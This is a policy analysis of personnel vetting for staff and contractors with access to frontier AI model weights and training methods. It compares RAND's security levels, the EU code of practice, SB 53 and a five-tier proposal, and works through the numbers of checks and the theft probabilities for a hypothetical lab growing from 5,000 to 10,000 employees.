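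| European Commission | Employees and contractors who have or might get access to unreleased weights | Background checks | Voluntary way of meeting a binding law | Reports to the EU's AI Office |
| SB 53 | Large frontier developers | None | Yes | No independent audit required |
| Thiergart and colleagues | Every position, and outside developers | Questionnaire for all; interviews for the top two tiers | No | The company's own security chief can accredit its facilities |

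RAND leaves insiders out of its plans until SL3, although it calls them one of the biggest risks at SL2. At SL3, it calls for vetting the people who can access the weights and limiting their number. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a connection that restricts how much data comes out. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may copy them. Even with no overlap between these groups, the total would be 170 people, or 3.4% of a lab with 5,000 employees. The limits are fixed numbers, so they do not rise when a company hires more staff.

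At SL4, RAND recommends treating people with direct access much as the US military treats those who handle nuclear weapons, with some monitoring of the employees and, if possible, help from counterintelligence agencies. It also suggests occasional integrity tests. It says nobody knows how well these tests predict behaviour, but that some have deterred misconduct.

Thiergart and colleagues assign every job to one of five tiers. Everyone fills in a questionnaire modelled on the SF-86, the long form used for federal security clearances. From the third tier up, people must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. From the fourth, they must also give notice of travel, and the fifth adds restrictions that continue after they leave the lab. The lab repeats its screening every 18 months in the lowest tier and every 13 months in the highest. Under RAND's SL3, labs would screen people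 with access to the weights more than twice as often as the highest tier, though Thiergart and colleagues also want intensive monitoring of that tier between screenings.

Giving everyone the long questionnaire doesn't fit well with matching checks to access. Someone has to read the answers, and a growing lab would build up a file on thousands of people's debts and foreign relatives, which a spy agency would want to steal. A shorter form for the lowest tier would avoid much of this work and risk.

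Thiergart and colleagues also doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to stop the most capable states. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* says the government could investigate and judge the people with the most sensitive access, which may require a new law, or labs could use the five tiers themselves, preferably with information from the government. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft, but that does not mean either company has adopted it.

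The EU code has more legal weight. Its drafters expected the security chapter to apply only to the companies with the most advanced models, about five to 15 in all. A company can refuse to sign and still comply with the EU's AI Act by other means, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's power to demand information, gain access to models or order a recall was due to begin on 2 August 2026. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, lists background checks as the first of the code's four requirements against insider threats. The requirement extends to people who might get access to the weights, so a lab has to check engineers before they have that access.

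SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against theft by insiders and outsiders, but lets them choose the method. They must follow the plan they publish, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise little about vetting.

### A lab that grows from 5,000 people to 10,000

A hypothetical lab has 5,000 employees, of whom 3,950 have ordinary access, 1,000 use unreleased models and 50 can move model weights. Over a year, it makes four checks on each person with ordinary access: identity, right to work, work history and criminal record. For users of unreleased models, it also checks foreign contacts, second jobs, company directorships and debts, within the limits of employment law. For the 50, it also interviews the employee and a referee separately, and repeats all ten checks after six months.

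If a lab doubles its headcount, the number of people using its unreleased models doubles too, but the lab can choose whether to double the number with top-tier access.

| Group | Checks per person | Checks at 5,000 staff | At 10,000, with 50 in the top tier | At 10,000, with 100 in the top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary access | 4 | 15,800 | 31,800 | 31,600 |
| Users of unreleased models | 8 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 16,000 |
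| People able to move weights | 20 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Total | | 24,800 | 48,800 | 49,600 |

Grading vetting by level of access saves work. If the lab gave everyone the top tier's checks, it would need 100,000 a year at the start and 200,000 after doubling, about four times the figures in the table.

Holding the top tier at 50 avoids only 800 checks out of almost 50,000. Interviews take longer than database searches, but even if every top-tier check took a full working day, the extra 1,000 would keep only four or five screeners busy, which a lab of 10,000 people can afford.

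Keeping the top tier small limits how many people could steal the weights. If each person in it carries the same independent yearly risk of one in 1,000 as the accounts in the OpenAI example, the chance that at least one of them tries in a given year is 4.9% with 50 people and 9.5% with 100. To offset an increase from 50 to 100 people by vetting alone, the lab would have to halve the risk that each person poses. That is a lot to expect when, as Martin and Mercer reported, specialists are still looking for reliable signs that someone will turn against an employer.

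Requiring two people to approve any copying would reduce the risk of theft far more. On the same assumptions, the chance that the group contains at least two willing thieves is 0.12% with 50 people and 0.46% with 100. The real chance of a theft would be higher, because a spy agency that had recruited one employee could look for a second, and an honest colleague might approve a request without reading it.

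Keeping the top access tier at a fixed size also helps when a lab is hiring fast. The lab can fill the tier's few vacancies with people whom colleagues have known for years. If the tier doubles along with the company, many of its members will be as new as everyone else.

### How many people have access now?

None of the companies that Senators Grassley and Banks questioned appears to have published how many people can access its model weights, so outsiders cannot tell how close the labs are to RAND's limits.

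*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on protecting the models that labs use internally, puts the security of frontier labs at roughly SL3. If labs fully followed RAND's advice for that level, no more than 20 people at each could copy the weights. But SL3 is meant to stop insiders, and Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does not cover insiders who have access to the weights. The essay's estimate therefore overstates Anthropic's protection against insiders, the threat that matters most for vetting.

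A lab could fairly safely publish the number of people who can move the weights. Investors and regulators could see from a figure such as "fewer than 50, unchanged since last year" whether access was growing with headcount, and a spy would not learn whom to approach. Publishing the names would be more dangerous because it would give spies a list of targets. At SL5, RAND recommends actively protecting the people who handle sensitive material.

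### The cost to research

Experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to model weights. Some told RAND that a lab could not secure its weights unless it cut the number of people with authorised access to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

Researchers who study how a model works internally need to look at its weights or at the calculations it makes with them, and RAND notes that popular software for this work gives the user full access. Under SL3 they would have to change their tools or work in an isolated room. OpenAI's project-by-project restrictions reportedly slowed its researchers too. Some of the people slowed by such limits would be trying to make models safer, and a lab should be especially reluctant to hold them up.

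RAND's main reply is that most people who use the weights do not need to be able to take them away. A lab can let a researcher run any code on the weights but limit how much data leaves the machine. In one of RAND's examples, each approved researcher may take out one gigabyte a month. At that rate, one person would need about 83 years to copy a one-terabyte model, but 50 people pooling their allowances could do it in 20 months. RAND also advises labs to assume that a thief could need only a tenth of the data or less, by storing each weight less precisely or taking only part of the model. Copying a tenth would take one person about eight years and 50 people two months. The limit on data is therefore much stronger if the lab also limits the number of accounts.

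Experts also disagreed about this method. Some considered it extremely useful and thought it would hardly disturb legitimate work, while others called it ineffective and very disruptive. Before setting a limit, a lab could settle part of the argument by measuring how much data its researchers take out in a month.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests asking staff how tighter security would affect what they work on and where. This is sensible, because researchers who find a rule unbearable will look for a way around it or for another employer. But staff will notice the delays security causes more than the thefts it prevents, so the security team should not let their answers alone decide the rules.

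### How a small group becomes a large one

A limit can fail without anyone deciding to abandon it. Suppose the lab in the example grants one temporary exception a week, for a deadline or a broken server, and later revokes only half of them. Even if each exception was reasonable, the top tier gains 26 people a year and doubles in size, passing 100 people within two years.

Thiergart and colleagues propose that a lab review the tier of each job every year and whenever its duties change. An annual review would find the 26 people, but some would have had access for months without needing it. RAND's better remedy is to give nobody permanent access. Permissions expire unless someone renews them, so the group with access shrinks if a manager does nothing. A lab could add a rule that nobody joins the top tier unless someone else leaves it. A manager who wants an exception would then have to argue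 with a colleague who stands to lose access, as well as the security team.

The top-tier group can also be too small. Thiergart and colleagues would allow only top-tier staff into the most secure areas unescorted, and always two at a time. Keeping two people in one such area around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or at least nine people on 40-hour weeks, not counting holidays. Five sites would use up most of a group of 50. A lab that limits the group's size without counting these shifts will either break its access rule or have exhausted staff approving each other's requests overnight.

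### Administrators and contractors

A list of people who work with the weights can miss people who control access to them. An administrator of the login system may never open a weights file, but could give their own account access to one. Engineers who manage encryption keys or backups can have similar power. RAND therefore treats any change to code or settings that affect the system's security as sensitive, and extends its six-monthly screening to people with access to any sensitive system. If the lab in the example had 30 such administrators, including them would bring its top tier to 80 people.

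Stray copies of the weights cause the same problem. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. Anyone who repairs or backs up such a laptop may be able to copy the model, whatever tier the lab has put them in, so a lab has to find all its copies before it can count who has access to them. RAND would forbid storing weights on laptops or researchers' own hardware even at SL2, where weights are kept only on servers.

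Contractors are easy to overlook because another company employs them and often vets them. At SL3, RAND would give no outside service access to the weights, which is difficult for labs that rent computers from cloud companies. Thiergart and colleagues would place outside developers in the same tiers as employees and have a top-tier employee escort any vendor in a secure area. But both proposals concentrate on weights or equipment, and the 50,000 people who judged Anthropic's answers through vendors could reach models without the usual filters without having access to either. Just Security's top grade comes closer to covering this danger because it includes people who can disable a model's safeguards. A lab would still have to put anyone who can use a model without its safeguards in at least the middle tier, even if they work for another company.

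### Methods that leak without any weights

Limiting access to weights does little to protect a lab's training methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that extends the 2024 framework, describes their value. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a company that stole two years of improvements could reach a given level with an eighth of the computing power it would otherwise need.

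The experts in the study considered it highly feasible for attackers at every skill level to exploit people and sloppy procedures, not just computers. They also worried about employees accidentally giving something away at a conference. A researcher who knows how the next model works but never touches its weights could be one of the company's most valuable people to a rival, yet a system based only on access to weights would put them in the middle tier at most.

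The lab can also define its top tier by what people know. If 300 of the 1,000 users of unreleased models in the example know important parts of the training method, giving them the deepest checks would add 3,600 a year to the original 24,800, or about 15%. But the top tier would then have 350 members, far above any of RAND's limits. The lab would also have checked them for warning signs without restricting what they could say.

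Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore make compartmentalisation their main recommendation, so that fewer people know a whole method. They think strong protection would disrupt daily work more for methods than for weights, because it could mean restricting researchers' travel and conversations. They accept that a lab may reasonably choose a high level of protection for its weights and a lower one for its methods. A company that competes for researchers who like to talk about their work probably can't sustain more than this. Its weights would be fairly safe from a researcher who leaves for a rival, but the secrecy of its methods would depend largely on the researcher honouring a confidentiality agreement.
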